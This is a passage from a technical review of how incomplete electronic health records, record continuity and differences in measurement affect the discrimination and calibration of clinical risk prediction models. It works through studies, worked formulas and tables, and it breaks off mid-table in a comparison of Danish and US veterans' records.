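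The model's AUC falls from 0.777 on complete records to 0.693 when records are missing. Refitting the model puts the groups in the right order and fully corrects the calibration, but it raises the AUC only to 0.698. Almost all of the drop in AUC therefore comes from the missing information.

Mismatch can matter more in models with hundreds of predictors. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, compared two models that predict death among intensive care patients. One summarised each patient's measurements over 48 hours, and the other also used their timing and frequency. Pike trained both on complete records, then randomly deleted about 75% of the measurements from the test records. The second model had been better on complete records, but on the sparse ones its log loss, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities, was 0.0050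 higher than the first model's. When Pike retrained both models on equally sparse records, the second was better again, by 0.0041. The sparse records still contained useful information about timing, but the weights learned from complete records were wrong for using it.

The retrained model did worse on complete records, where its log loss rose by 0.0175. Weights that suit sparse records may not suit full ones, so a hospital whose records become more complete may need to refit its model again. Lasko and colleagues describe a similar problem between hospitals. Adding a new site's data to the training set can raise performance there to the original level, but the resulting model may be nearly useless at a third site.

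### Predictors measured differently in two settings

Missing codes are one form of a broader problem that statisticians call predictor measurement heterogeneity, in which two settings measure the same predictor differently. One clinic may weigh its patients, for example, while another asks them their weight. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give an approximate AUC for a single predictor that follows a bell curve in cases and another in non-cases:

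AUC = Φ[(mean in cases − mean in non-cases) ÷ √(variance in cases + variance in non-cases)]

Random measurement error makes cases and non-cases harder to tell apart, much as missing codes do. If a predictor is normally distributed in both groups, with means that differ by 1 and variances of 1, the AUC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Random error with a variance of 1 doubles both variances, and the AUC falls to Φ(1/2), or 0.69.

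By contrast, a constant error, such as a device reading five units too high for everyone, doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. *How variation in predictor measurement affects the discriminative ability and transportability* (Pajouheshnia, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) confirms this for logistic regression, provided that the error is the same in cases and non-cases. The paper also found that when the differences between settings are more complex, the AUC becomes hard to predict and can even rise. It illustrates these results with a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, whose predictors include the D-dimer blood test.

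Luijken and colleagues then simulated 432 combinations of measurement methods, usually building a model on one sample of 2,000 patients and testing it on others of the same size. They also report the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

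| Measurements in the target population, single-predictor model | AUC at development | AUC in target population | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise than at development | 0.75 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.25–0.43 |
| More precise than at development | 0.66 | 0.68–0.78 | 2.16–3.16 |

The second row shows that the AUC alone is not enough to judge how well a model moves to a new setting. Better measurements improved the ranking, but the predicted risks were badly wrong because the model had learned to give little weight to a noisy predictor. When the team refitted the model to the noisier measurements, the calibration slope was 1 and only the AUC fell. They conclude that miscalibration is caused by a difference in measurement between settings, not by measurement error itself. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also warns that such differences can severely affect ranking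 and "in particular" calibration.

The diabetes example follows the first row. The calibration slope of the model built on complete records falls to 0.68 at 25% capture. However, missing codes also change the average predicted risk, which purely random error did not do in these simulations. Random error makes some readings too high and others too low, so its effects on the average roughly cancel. Missing codes only remove risk factors, so they lower predictions when, as here, the predictor raises the risk.

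Luijken and colleagues also found that a model's performance suffered less when one of its two predictors was measured consistently. This may help to explain why van Doorn, Brakenhoff and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases*, found that inaccurate diagnosis codes did almost no harm. They calculated the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score for 2,363 Dutch patients with atrial fibrillation, first from family doctors' codes and then from a manual check of each patient's whole file. The two versions often disagreed but predicted death about equally well, with AUCs of 0.685 and 0.682 and similar calibration. Age, which can contribute two points to the score and strongly predicts death, came from municipal registers and was the same in both versions.

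That result says little about low capture, because the codes in these records tended to overstate disease. According to the codes, 28.1% of the patients had heart failure, but the manual check confirmed it in only 18.3%. The other four diagnoses in the score were also more common in the codes. The diabetes example can include such errors. If a proportion f of people without diabetes have a false code, the formula becomes:

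AUC = ½ + (c − f)(p₁ − p₀)/2

At 80% capture with 5% false codes, the AUC is 0.65 instead of 0.66. Unlike missing codes alone, false codes also lower the average risk among patients who have a code.

Another study also found little effect from differences in data quality. *Examining the impact of data quality and completeness of electronic health records* (2019) tested whether such differences explained why QRISK3, a British model of cardiovascular risk, was miscalibrated in some family practices. Practices with larger unexplained differences in risk had data of similar quality to the others, and the predictors had similar effects across practices. However, the study judged misclassification indirectly, by comparing how often risk factors appeared in each practice's data. It also compared only family practices, and completeness may drop much more when a model moves from well-recorded to poorly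 recorded patients.

### Mixing well-recorded and poorly recorded patients

Many datasets combine patients with high and low capture rates. Suppose 20% of the 1,000 patients have a capture rate of 80%, the rest have a capture rate of 25%, and the two groups are equally healthy. The AUC compares every case with every non-case, whichever group each belongs to, so there are four kinds of pair.

| Case | Non-case | Share of pairs | Cases with a code | Non-cases with a code | AUC |
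|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well recorded | Well recorded | 4% | 48% | 16% | 0.660 |
| Well recorded | Poorly recorded | 16% | 48% | 5% | 0.715 |
| Poorly recorded | Well recorded | 16% | 15% | 16% | 0.495 |
| Poorly recorded | Poorly recorded | 64% | 15% | 5% | 0.550 |

The pooled AUC is the average of the four values, weighted by their share of pairs:

0.04 × 0.660 + 0.16 × 0.715 + 0.16 × 0.495 + 0.64 × 0.550 = 0.572

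The same method works for any number of groups. The weight of each kind of pair is the share of all cases that are in one group multiplied by the share of all non-cases that are in the other.

The AUC in the third row is slightly worse than chance. Diabetes is three times as common among the cases, but so many of their diagnoses are missing from the records that the non-cases, whose records are more complete, are slightly more likely to have a diabetes code. A model would rank a patient with a full record and a modest risk above a sicker patient whose history is in another hospital's system.

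The pooled AUC is low in this example because most of the patients have poor records, not because the groups are mixed. It equals the average of the two groups' own AUCs, weighted by size (0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.572), because the unusually easy comparisons in the second row cancel out the unusually hard ones in the third.

The balance depends on both groups having the same proportion of cases. If the well-recorded group contained 40% of all cases but still 20% of non-cases, there would be more easy comparisons and the pooled AUC would rise to 0.605. If it contained only 10% of cases, the AUC would fall to 0.556. Capture rates within each group are the same in all three versions. Two hospitals with equally incomplete records can therefore report different AUCs simply because sicker patients have fuller records at one and emptier records at the other.

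Pooling also makes predictions miscalibrated within each group. A model fitted to the pooled data predicts a risk of 8.6% for every patient without a code, unless it includes record completeness as a predictor. That is correct on average, but the true risk for these patients is 6.4% in the well-recorded group and 9.0% in the other. An overall calibration check would not reveal either error.

### Missing outcomes

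So far, the data have included every stay for heart failure. Now suppose the pooled dataset contains only 60% of these stays in the well-recorded group and 25% in the poorly recorded group, whether or not the patient has a diabetes code. Patients whose stay is missing count as non-cases.

| | Well recorded | Poorly recorded | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 20 | 80 | 100 |
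| Cases in the data | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| True AUC | 0.660 | 0.550 | 0.572 |
| Apparent AUC | 0.653 | 0.546 | 0.597 |

The missing outcomes make the model look slightly worse within each group but better overall. Within a group, missed cases are counted as non-cases, and because many of these missed cases have a diabetes code, the recorded cases and non-cases look more alike. In the pooled data, a change in who counts as a case outweighs this effect. Well-recorded patients make up 20% of the true cases but 37.5% of the recorded ones (12 of 32). Their diabetes is the most likely to be in the data, so the recorded cases are easier to identify than the full set of true cases.

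The overly favorable result therefore depends on the same patients having better data on both diabetes and heart failure. If the dataset still contained 32 of the 100 cases but missed the same proportion of cases in both groups, the apparent pooled AUC would be 0.567, slightly below the true value.

The effect on calibration is larger. In this pooled population, the model built on complete records predicts about 70 events, so it underestimates the true total of 100. But only 32 events are in the data, so the model appears to overestimate the total by a factor of more than two. An analyst who trusted the data would lower predictions that are already too low.

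Wang, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating risk-prediction models using data from electronic health records*, measured missing outcomes among 4,548 patients with heart failure discharged from hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's system. Of the 1,143 who returned to a hospital within 30 days, 29% went to a Pennsylvania hospital outside that system. Missing those readmissions made the prediction models look less accurate. In simulations, estimates of how much one model improves on another could be too high or too low, depending on whether patients with higher predictor values were more or less likely to have a missed outcome.

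Missing outcomes can also damage a model during development, because events appear rarer in the data than they are. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, a Dutch study of 89,491 patients, predicted first heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The reference model identified these events from both diagnosis and medication codes. When the researchers used only diagnosis codes, the model systematically underestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of 0.84 (the ideal is 0). Excluding every patient with a missing predictor value led the model to overestimate risk, with an intercept of −0.52.

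A model trained on recorded outcomes may learn to predict who gets a diagnosis instead of who has the disease. Jeong and colleagues tested this among people with no record of anaemia at enrolment. They trained one model to identify anaemia shown by blood tests and another to predict diagnoses or treatments recorded over the following five years. The second model's AUC was 0.06 higher than the first's for predicting later records, but 0.08 lower for identifying people whose blood tests already showed anaemia. Of the models trained on four different labels, it ranked first at predicting later records and last at identifying existing anaemia.

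A hospital that compared the models using recorded diagnoses would therefore pick the one that was worst at finding anaemia. The ranking did not reverse for diabetes. Doctors record diabetes much sooner than anaemia, so the diagnoses later recorded are a better indication of who has the disease.

### When the existence of a record is informative

The example has also assumed that cases and non-cases in the same group have the same capture rate. Sicker patients often see doctors more and so have more chances to receive a code. If c₁ is the capture rate for cases and c₀ the rate for non-cases, the AUC is:

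AUC = ½ + (c₁p₁ − c₀p₀)/2

With capture rates of 80% for cases and 25% for non-cases, the AUC is 0.715, up from 0.70 with complete records. This is informative presence, since a code now indicates both that a patient has diabetes and has been seeing doctors. Missing records raise the AUC whenever p₀(1 − c₀) is greater than p₁(1 − c₁), that is, whenever unrecorded diabetes is more common among non-cases (here 15%) than among cases (12%).

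Despite the higher AUC, the model is seriously miscalibrated. Of the 93 patients who now have a code, 48 are cases, so their true risk is 52%, but a model built on complete records still predicts 25%. AUC and calibration can also diverge when the patients themselves differ. *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* (Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues, 2023) simulated populations with different ages, genes and protein levels. In the new populations, models that relied on consequences of the disease, such as memory test results, tended to have a higher AUC but worse calibration than models that relied on causes.

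Capture can also be lower in cases than in non-cases. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) compared the EHRs of All of Us volunteers with what they reported about their own health. Both the records and the predictions based on them were less reliable for people with poorer access to care. If these people are also at higher risk, diagnoses will be missing more often in cases. Swapping the capture rates in the example, so that cases have 25% and non-cases 80%, reduces the AUC to 0.495.

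The decision to order a test can be informative whatever the result. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) analysed 11,362 intensive care stays. Doctors measured lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, within 24 hours in about half of them. In-hospital mortality was 18.4% in the stays with a measurement and 10.3% in those without. Applying the formula for a yes/no predictor to these figures gives an AUC of about 0.58 for a model whose only input is whether the test was ordered, which is higher than the AUC for the diabetes code at 25% capture.

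Selective testing also makes it risky to build a model only on patients who have a particular test result. Delord fitted a model to the stays with a lactate measurement, using only routine information such as age, heart rate and kidney function. For the stays without a lactate measurement, the model predicted an average risk of death of 12.3%, but 10.3% of those patients died.

Delord shows that this kind of error arises when doctors order tests in response to signs of illness that the model lacks, but not when the decision to test depends only on predictors in the model, however strong that dependence is. In this case, patients on mechanical ventilation were more likely to have a lactate test even after Delord accounted for the model's predictors. Filling in the missing lactate values from the patients who had the test still left an overestimate of about two percentage points.

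Testing habits differ between hospitals, so an AUC gain from informative presence may not carry over to a new hospital. Pike first trained models on 7,762 patients at one institution. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements as predictors raised the AUC from 0.870 to 0.876 among later patients at the same institution, but adding them lowered the AUC from 0.819 to 0.818 across 204 other hospitals. These predictors did improve models trained on the multi-hospital data, both at hospitals not used in training and at the original institution, even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients.

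Pike suggests that training on data collected with varied measurement habits helps a model learn which patterns hold elsewhere. The comparison cannot prove this, because the two databases also differ in their patients, clinical practices and definitions.

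## Performance by record continuity in linked US hospital data

Researchers with EHRs linked to claims can group patients by record continuity and check how well a model predicts in each group. This measures transportability only if they use the same model in every group.

Three American studies used different designs. *The Impact of Longitudinal Data-Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* (2023) applied existing risk scores to patients with different levels of record continuity. Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, built separate models for high- and low-continuity patients. Huang and colleagues tried every combination of training and test group.

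| Model learned from | Tested on high continuity | Tested on low continuity | Tested on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High continuity | Kar and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
| Low continuity | Huang and colleagues | Kar and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
| Pooled data | Huang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
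| Other data (existing scores) | *The Impact of Longitudinal Data-Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* | Same study | – |

Only Huang and colleagues report how models trained on patients with high record continuity perform on patients with low continuity and on the pooled population. A hospital needs these results if it wants to build a model on its best-recorded patients and use it on everyone.

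### Existing scores at four levels of continuity

The 2023 study of existing scores covered 319,740 patients in two Massachusetts networks and 125,380 in a North Carolina network. All were at least 65, had Medicare claims and had at least one encounter in the EHR. The researchers calculated the same four scores that Jin and colleagues had found to be badly wrong in many low-continuity patients, and divided the patients into quarters by predicted continuity. In North Carolina, the scores calculated from the EHR alone had these AUCs:

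| Score | Outcome | Lowest-continuity quarter | Highest-continuity quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined comorbidity score | Death within a year | 0.583 | 0.739 |
| Claims-based frailty index | Death | 0.539 | 0.647 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | Ischaemic stroke | 0.556 | 0.637 |
| HAS-BLED | Bleeding | 0.517 | 0.556 |

All four scores ranked patients better where the records were more complete. HAS-BLED was barely better than chance in the lowest quarter of record continuity and not much better in the highest. Adding claims data made little difference to the AUCs in the highest quarter, so HAS-BLED's poor result there probably comes more from the score itself than from gaps in the records.

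A rising AUC does not prove that missing records are to blame, because the patients in each quarter may differ in other ways too. A better comparison scores the same patients twice, once from the EHR alone and once from the EHR plus claims. The patients and the formula stay the same, and so do the outcomes if they come from the same source both times. Any change in the AUC must then come from the information that the claims add. Lin's 2022 slides include preliminary results of this kind:

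| Score | Lowest quarter, EHR alone | Lowest quarter, with claims | Highest quarter, EHR alone | Highest quarter, with claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined comorbidity score | 0.562 | 0.806 | 0.838 | 0.866 |
| Claims-based frailty index | 0.527 | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.605 | 0.809 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| HAS-BLED | 0.549 | 0.753 | 0.750 | 0.781 |

With the EHR alone, the comorbidity score's AUC is 0.276 lower in the quarter of patients with the lowest record continuity than in the quarter with the highest. With claims, the difference is 0.060. Missing records therefore account for nearly four-fifths of the gap, and other differences between the patients may explain the rest. For the frailty index, the gap disappears with claims.

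The one-predictor formula from the previous section can be used to estimate roughly how much information is missing. In that formula, the part of the AUC above 0.5 shrinks in proportion to the capture rate. In the lowest quarter, the comorbidity score's AUC is 0.306 above 0.5 with claims and 0.062 above 0.5 without them, as the formula would predict if the EHR captured about 20% of the relevant diagnoses. The same calculation gives 92% in the highest quarter. A score with many items will not follow the formula exactly.

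The two scores that predict death provide the most reliable evidence. It is unclear from Lin's slides whether the strokes and bleeds came from the same source in both columns. If they did not, the outcomes differed between the columns as well as the predictors. The stroke results are also uneven. The AUC from the EHR alone was 0.814 in the third quarter of record continuity but 0.757 in the highest.

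This design tests one fixed model at different levels of completeness. However, the scores were developed on other data, so the results may not apply to a model that a hospital builds on its own high-continuity patients. Clinical scores such as CHA₂DS₂-VASc give points instead of probabilities, so researchers cannot check their calibration directly.

### Separate models for each group

Kar and colleagues also used data from two Massachusetts networks linked to Medicare claims, training models on 180,950 patients from one network and validating them on 103,061 from the other. The patients were at least 65 and either had a cardiovascular condition or risk factor, such as diabetes, high blood pressure or a past stroke, or took a related drug. The predictors came from the previous year and included age, sex, race, diagnoses, drugs and the number of visits and hospital stays. In each network,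 the 20% of patients with the highest predicted continuity formed the high-continuity group, and the rest formed the low-continuity group.

The outcomes were death, major bleeding, and a major cardiovascular event (a heart attack or stroke), all within one year. For each outcome and group, the team compared five types of model:

- logistic regression
- LASSO, a form of regression that can drop weak predictors
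- random forests, which average many decision trees
- gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors
- Bayesian additive regression trees, which also combine many trees

They tried each type of model with and without two ways of preparing the data. One condensed the predictors into fewer variables, and the other created artificial examples of patients with the outcome because there were few real ones. They then chose the version with the highest AUC in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing. No single type of model was best throughout.

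The next table shows the results in the validation network. Event rates use the EHR and claims together.

| Outcome | Continuity | Patients with event | Events captured by EHR | AUC, outcomes from EHR and claims | AUC, outcomes from EHR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | High | 4.5% | 88.5% | 0.849 | 0.848 |
| Death | Low | 9.1% | 80.5% | 0.743 | 0.744 |
| Cardiovascular event | High | 20.0% | 59.9% | 0.802 | 0.835 |
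| Cardiovascular event | Low | 26.8% | 28.1% | 0.659 | 0.750 |
| Major bleeding | High | 14.4% | 55.4% | 0.635 | 0.703 |
| Major bleeding | Low | 18.7% | 24.1% | 0.567 | 0.662 |

The AUC was higher in the high-continuity group for every outcome, even though the low-continuity models were trained on about four times as many patients.

Missing outcomes also made high-continuity patients appear to be at higher risk than low-continuity patients, when they were actually at lower risk. In the EHR alone, 12.0% of high-continuity patients and 7.5% of low-continuity patients had a recorded cardiovascular event. With claims included, the figures were 20.0% and 26.8%.

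The same hospital would also have overestimated the performance of its low-continuity model. The model's AUC for cardiovascular events was 0.750 on outcomes from the EHR alone but 0.659 on the fuller outcomes, probably because patients whose events are recorded in the EHR tend to have fuller histories there too.

This may also explain what Kar and colleagues call "optimism", the drop in AUC from training to validation. For cardiovascular events, the drop was 0.081 in the low-continuity group and 0.029 in the high-continuity group, and they interpreted the larger drop as overfitting. However, these validation AUCs use outcomes from the EHR and claims, while the training AUCs appear to use outcomes from the EHR alone. In the low-continuity group, the training AUC was 0.740, close to the validation AUC of 0.750 on EHR outcomes. Training AUCs and validation AUCs on EHR outcomes differ by no more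 than 0.01 for both non-fatal outcomes in both groups. If the training AUCs do use EHR outcomes, the models performed almost as well in the validation network as in the training network, and most of the "optimism" comes from switching to better outcome data.

Kar and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of patients flagged by a model who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. These validation results use outcomes from the EHR alone:

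| Outcome | AUPRC, high continuity | AUPRC, low continuity | Event rate in EHR, high continuity | Event rate in EHR, low continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.195 | 0.205 | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Cardiovascular event | 0.481 | 0.372 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Major bleeding | 0.206 | 0.189 | 8.0% | 4.5% |

Kar and colleagues describe the AUPRC as consistently higher in the high-continuity group, but it was slightly lower for death. AUPRCs are also hard to compare between the groups, because a model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the event rate, and the event rates differ. The low-continuity model had the higher ratio of AUPRC to event rate for cardiovascular events (5.0 versus 4.0), and the high-continuity model had the higher ratio for death (4.9 versus 2.8).

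### Differences between the patients

Kar and colleagues attribute the differences in AUC mainly to record continuity and recommend building models on high-continuity patients. But they appear to have trained and tested each model within the same continuity group, so their results do not show how a model built on high-continuity patients would perform on low-continuity patients, or whether it would do better for them than one built on their own data.

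In the validation network, 9.1% of low-continuity patients died within a year, twice the rate among high-continuity patients. Incomplete EHRs cannot explain this difference, because the researchers also identified deaths through Medicare data and the national death index. Kar and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two groups had similar diagnoses in claims data, but such a large difference in mortality suggests that their health differed in this study.

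The continuity algorithm may partly explain the higher death rate among low-continuity patients. It gives higher scores to patients who have screening tests, and people close to death are less likely to have them. Patients who get their routine care elsewhere may also come to a large hospital network only when they are seriously ill. A higher death rate doesn't necessarily reduce the AUC. But if the low-continuity patients were more alike in their risk of death, they would be harder to rank even with complete records.

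The results for death rule out missing outcomes as the main explanation. Changing the source of the outcomes altered the AUC by 0.001 in each group, while the gap between the groups was 0.106. The remaining explanations are missing predictors and differences between the patients. Lin's results for the comorbidity score suggest that missing predictors matter more, since adding claims closed most of the gap between the highest and lowest quarters. But we can't infer from them how much of Kar's gap has the same cause, because the models and continuity groups were different.

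It is also unclear which predictors the models in Kar's study used. The team attributes the performance gap to diagnoses made elsewhere that were missing from the EHR and so unavailable to the models, but the methods section describes predictors from both the EHR and claims. If the models also had the diagnoses from claims, missing records could explain little of the gap for death, and differences between the patients would be the more likely cause.

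### Testing one model on both groups

Huang and colleagues tested type 2 diabetes prediction models across continuity groups, using Florida EHRs linked to Medicaid and Medicare claims. They defined type 2 diabetes in three ways. The broadest definition required two outpatient diagnoses within 18 months or one diagnosis during a hospital stay. Of the 24,043 patients who met it, about 25% had high continuity.

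The team matched each of these patients to one person without a diabetes diagnosis, who had the same age, sex and MPEC. They then trained random forests to tell the two apart. The predictors included body mass index, blood pressure, smoking, race and ethnicity, and diagnoses such as hypertension. For patients with diabetes, the model used information from at least 60 days before the first diagnosis. These are the AUCs for the broadest definition:

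| Trained on | Tested on high continuity | Tested on low continuity | Tested on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High continuity | 0.901 | 0.569 | 0.651 |
| Low continuity | 0.600 | 0.795 | 0.748 |
| Pooled data | 0.860 | 0.788 | 0.806 |

The model trained on high-continuity patients had an AUC of 0.901 in that group but 0.569 among low-continuity patients. The AUC also fell under the narrower definitions, from 0.922 to 0.642 for the one that required a diabetes drug and from 0.944 to 0.675 for the one that required a high blood sugar test result.

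Differences in insurance do not explain the drop, although about three-quarters of the high-continuity patients with diabetes had Medicaid, compared with 38% of the low-continuity patients. When the team trained and tested models only on people with Medicaid, the AUC still fell from 0.906 to 0.587. Among people with Medicare, it fell from 0.932 to 0.550.

Taken at face value, these results mean that most of the loss came from unsuitable weights rather than a lack of information. Training on low-continuity patients raised the AUC in that group from 0.569 to 0.795, recovering 0.226 of the 0.332 drop, so their records contained enough information for much better predictions. In the two-predictor example in the previous section, refitting recovered only 0.005 of a 0.084 drop.

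Lin's slides show how incomplete records could lead a model to learn the wrong weights. They compare pneumonia rates in people who did and did not start a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid. With the EHR and claims combined, the rate was 1.35 to 1.47 times as high among users in every quartile of record continuity. With the EHR alone, the ratio was 1.37 in the highest quartile, 3.45 in the second lowest and 1.94 in the lowest. A model trained on EHR data from the second-lowest quartile would probably give the drug far too much weight for well-recorded patients. Lin suggests that people who start a drug are more likely to have later visits in the same system, which would make their pneumonia more likely to be recorded in the EHR.

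In Huang's study, training on pooled data seems to avoid most of the loss. The pooled model had an AUC of 0.788 among low-continuity patients, almost the same as the model trained only on them. It performed worse for high-continuity patients when there were few of them. In the Medicare data, only 11% of the patients with diabetes had high continuity, and the pooled model's AUC in that group was 0.688, compared with 0.932 for a model trained on high-continuity patients. In the Medicaid data, where the share was 40%, the AUCs were 0.874 and 0.906.

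When tested on pooled data, the high-continuity model had an AUC of 0.651, almost exactly the average of its AUCs in the two groups, weighted by the number of patients. This is expected when both groups contain the same proportion of cases, as in the example in the previous section. Huang and colleagues ensured equal proportions by matching on MPEC, so half of each group had diabetes. The proportions would probably differ in an ordinary hospital population, so the pooled result may not apply there.

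### Problems with the Florida results

Models lost a surprising amount of performance when moved in either direction between low-continuity and high-continuity patients. In Huang's study, moving from low-continuity to high-continuity patients reduced the AUC from 0.795 to 0.600. If low-continuity records differed only in containing less information, a model trained on them should still work reasonably well on fuller records. In Luijken and colleagues' simulations, moving a model with one predictor to more precise measurements improved its AUC. Models with several predictors can lose performance when measurements become more precise, but other features of Huang's study could also have contributed to the drop.

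Huang and colleagues do not describe how they separated the training patients from the test patients. If some patients were in both sets, the AUC would be too high in every cell except those where the model was trained on high-continuity patients and tested on low-continuity patients, or the reverse, because those groups do not overlap. The AUC of 0.569 would still be correct, but the AUC of 0.901 would be too high, which would exaggerate the drop. Pooled training would also look better than it was.

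Race and ethnicity had an unusually large influence too. In one analysis, removing them reduced the AUC from 0.838 to 0.698. The team did not match patients on race or ethnicity, and the make-up of the two groups differed. About 21% of the high-continuity patients with diabetes were Hispanic, compared with 11% of the low-continuity patients. The high-continuity model may have learned how race and ethnicity related to diabetes in its own group, and that relationship may not have held in the other group. Its false alarms are consistent with this explanation:

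| Patients without diabetes | Wrongly flagged, high continuity | Wrongly flagged, low continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 3% | 25% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 8% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 17% | 70% |

Whatever the cause of these errors, a hospital that used this model to decide whom to test for diabetes would unnecessarily test most of its Hispanic low-continuity patients without diabetes.

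The choice of index dates may also have made patients with and without diabetes easier to distinguish. The index date was always the date of an encounter for people without diabetes, but for people with diabetes it was 60 days before their diagnosis, whether or not they had an encounter that day. The models might therefore have detected signs of a recent visit, which could vary with record continuity, instead of signs of approaching diabetes.

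It is unclear how the team divided the patients, because the paper gives the cut-off for high continuity as an MPEC of 20% in one place and as the top 20% of patients in another. It also reports a median MPEC of 34.4%, which is hard to reconcile with only a quarter of patients scoring 20% or more. MPEC can be too low for people who had only outpatient care, so some patients in the low-continuity group may have had well-captured visits but no hospital stays.

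The paper is an unfinished draft that still has "xx" in place of the study dates and gives no confidence intervals for the AUCs. Lee and colleagues, whose team includes three of the paper's authors, still cited it as a preprint in July 2026. It provides some evidence that a model can lose performance when it moves from high-continuity to low-continuity patients, but its figures are not reliable estimates of the size of that loss.

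The researchers could test the cause of the drop more directly by adding diagnoses from the linked claims to the low-continuity patients' records and applying the high-continuity model to them again. If the AUC rose from 0.569 to nearly 0.901, missing records would be the likely cause. If it barely changed, the cause would more likely be the study design or differences between the two groups of patients.

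Neither this study nor Kar's reports calibration. Calibration would be difficult to assess in Huang's data because the matching meant that half of the patients had diabetes. Predicted risks from such a model would need adjusting to the true frequency of diabetes before doctors could use them.

### Creating gaps in complete histories

No other published study appears to have taken a model trained on high-continuity patients and tested it on low-continuity or pooled patients from the same US network. Weber Lab's *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records (EHRs) for patients* describes a closely related project, led by Griffin Weber at Harvard, that ran from September 2020 to August 2024 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. One of its goals was to help researchers predict how well a model trained on one EHR dataset would work on others with "different data completeness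 profiles".

The researchers planned to split national claims data by provider group, so that each part resembled the incomplete record one provider would hold. Because they would still have the full history, they would know what was missing from each part.

They planned to use these data to test filters that select patients with more complete records, such as a requirement for at least one visit a year. They would then try the filters on EHR data from one large medical centre, followed by a network of 57 institutions, and check whether the filters improved a model that predicts hospital admissions. In an earlier study of seven institutions, Weber's group found that such filters tended to select sicker patients who sought care more often. But Kar's high-continuity patients had the lower death rate, so different ways of selecting patients with more complete records may shift the case mix in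 opposite directions.

Researchers could also use the divided claims to isolate the effect of missing records on a trained model. They could train a model on complete histories, then test it on both the complete and the partial histories of a separate set of patients. The test patients and their outcomes would be identical in both tests, so any loss of performance would come from the missing records. Researchers could also measure calibration, which is difficult in a matched study like Huang's.

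None of the seven publications listed on the project's website reports such a test. Five are about COVID-19, one is about how to read studies based on EHRs, and one is about privacy when researchers search several hospitals' databases. Weber also co-wrote *A broadly applicable approach to enrich electronic-health-record cohorts*, the source of the loyalty score, but the score does not measure how a model trained on high-scoring patients performs on other patients.

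Later work by Lin and colleagues includes *The Impact of Low EHR-Continuity on Effect Estimates* (Jin, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which compared patients with different levels of continuity in two EHR databases linked to Medicare. The study examined how continuity affects estimates of the risks of pneumonia and major bleeding with particular drugs, not how well a prediction model performs.

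## Performance when models move between national record systems

Two studies have applied a trained model, unchanged, to another country's health records. *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer* (Placido, Yuan et al., 2023) tested a model trained on Danish records on records from the United States, and its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.71. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung et al., 2025) tested a British model of more than 1,000 diseases on Danish records, and its average AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.67. Unlike Kar's comparison of separate models, both studies measure transportability directly. But the patients, coding habits and completeness of the records all differed between countries, so the drops in AUC can't be attributed to completeness alone.

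### A cancer model moves from Denmark to the United States

Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late to cure it, and scanning everyone would cost too much, so Placido and colleagues wanted to identify a small high-risk group worth monitoring. They used the Danish National Patient Registry, which covers hospital admissions since 1977 and outpatient and emergency hospital visits since 1995. After filtering, they had histories for 6.2 million people, of whom 23,985 developed the cancer. Their best model was a transformer, a type of neural network that learns how the entries in a sequence relate to each other. Its inputs were diagnosis codes, the patient's age at each diagnosis, and the time between diagnoses.

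The American data came from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for former members of the armed forces. The team sampled about 3 million patients, including about 3,900 with the cancer. They translated the American codes into Danish ones but did not otherwise adapt the model. These are the results for predicting cancer within 36 months:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Relative risk in the top 0.1% |
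|---|---|---|---|
| Danish data | Danish data | 0.879 | 104.6 |
| Danish data | VA data | 0.710 | 57.4 |
| VA data | VA data | 0.775 | 80.4 |

The Danish model lost 45% of its AUC above 0.5 when it was applied to veterans. However, the highest-scoring 1,000 patients per million still had a relative risk of 57, meaning that their cancer rate was 57 times the rate among all patients. Placido and colleagues point out that a small health system that cannot train its own model might therefore still benefit from a foreign one.

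### Longer histories and denser histories

It is hard to say which country had the more complete records:

| | Danish registry | VA data |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1977–2018 | 1999–2020 |
| Care covered | Hospital care | Hospital and primary care, plus outside care that the VA paid for |
| Median length of history | 23 years | 12 years |
| Median diagnosis codes per patient | 22 | 188 |
| Men among all patients | 49.7% | 85.7% |
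| Men among patients with the cancer | 49.5% | 96.7% |

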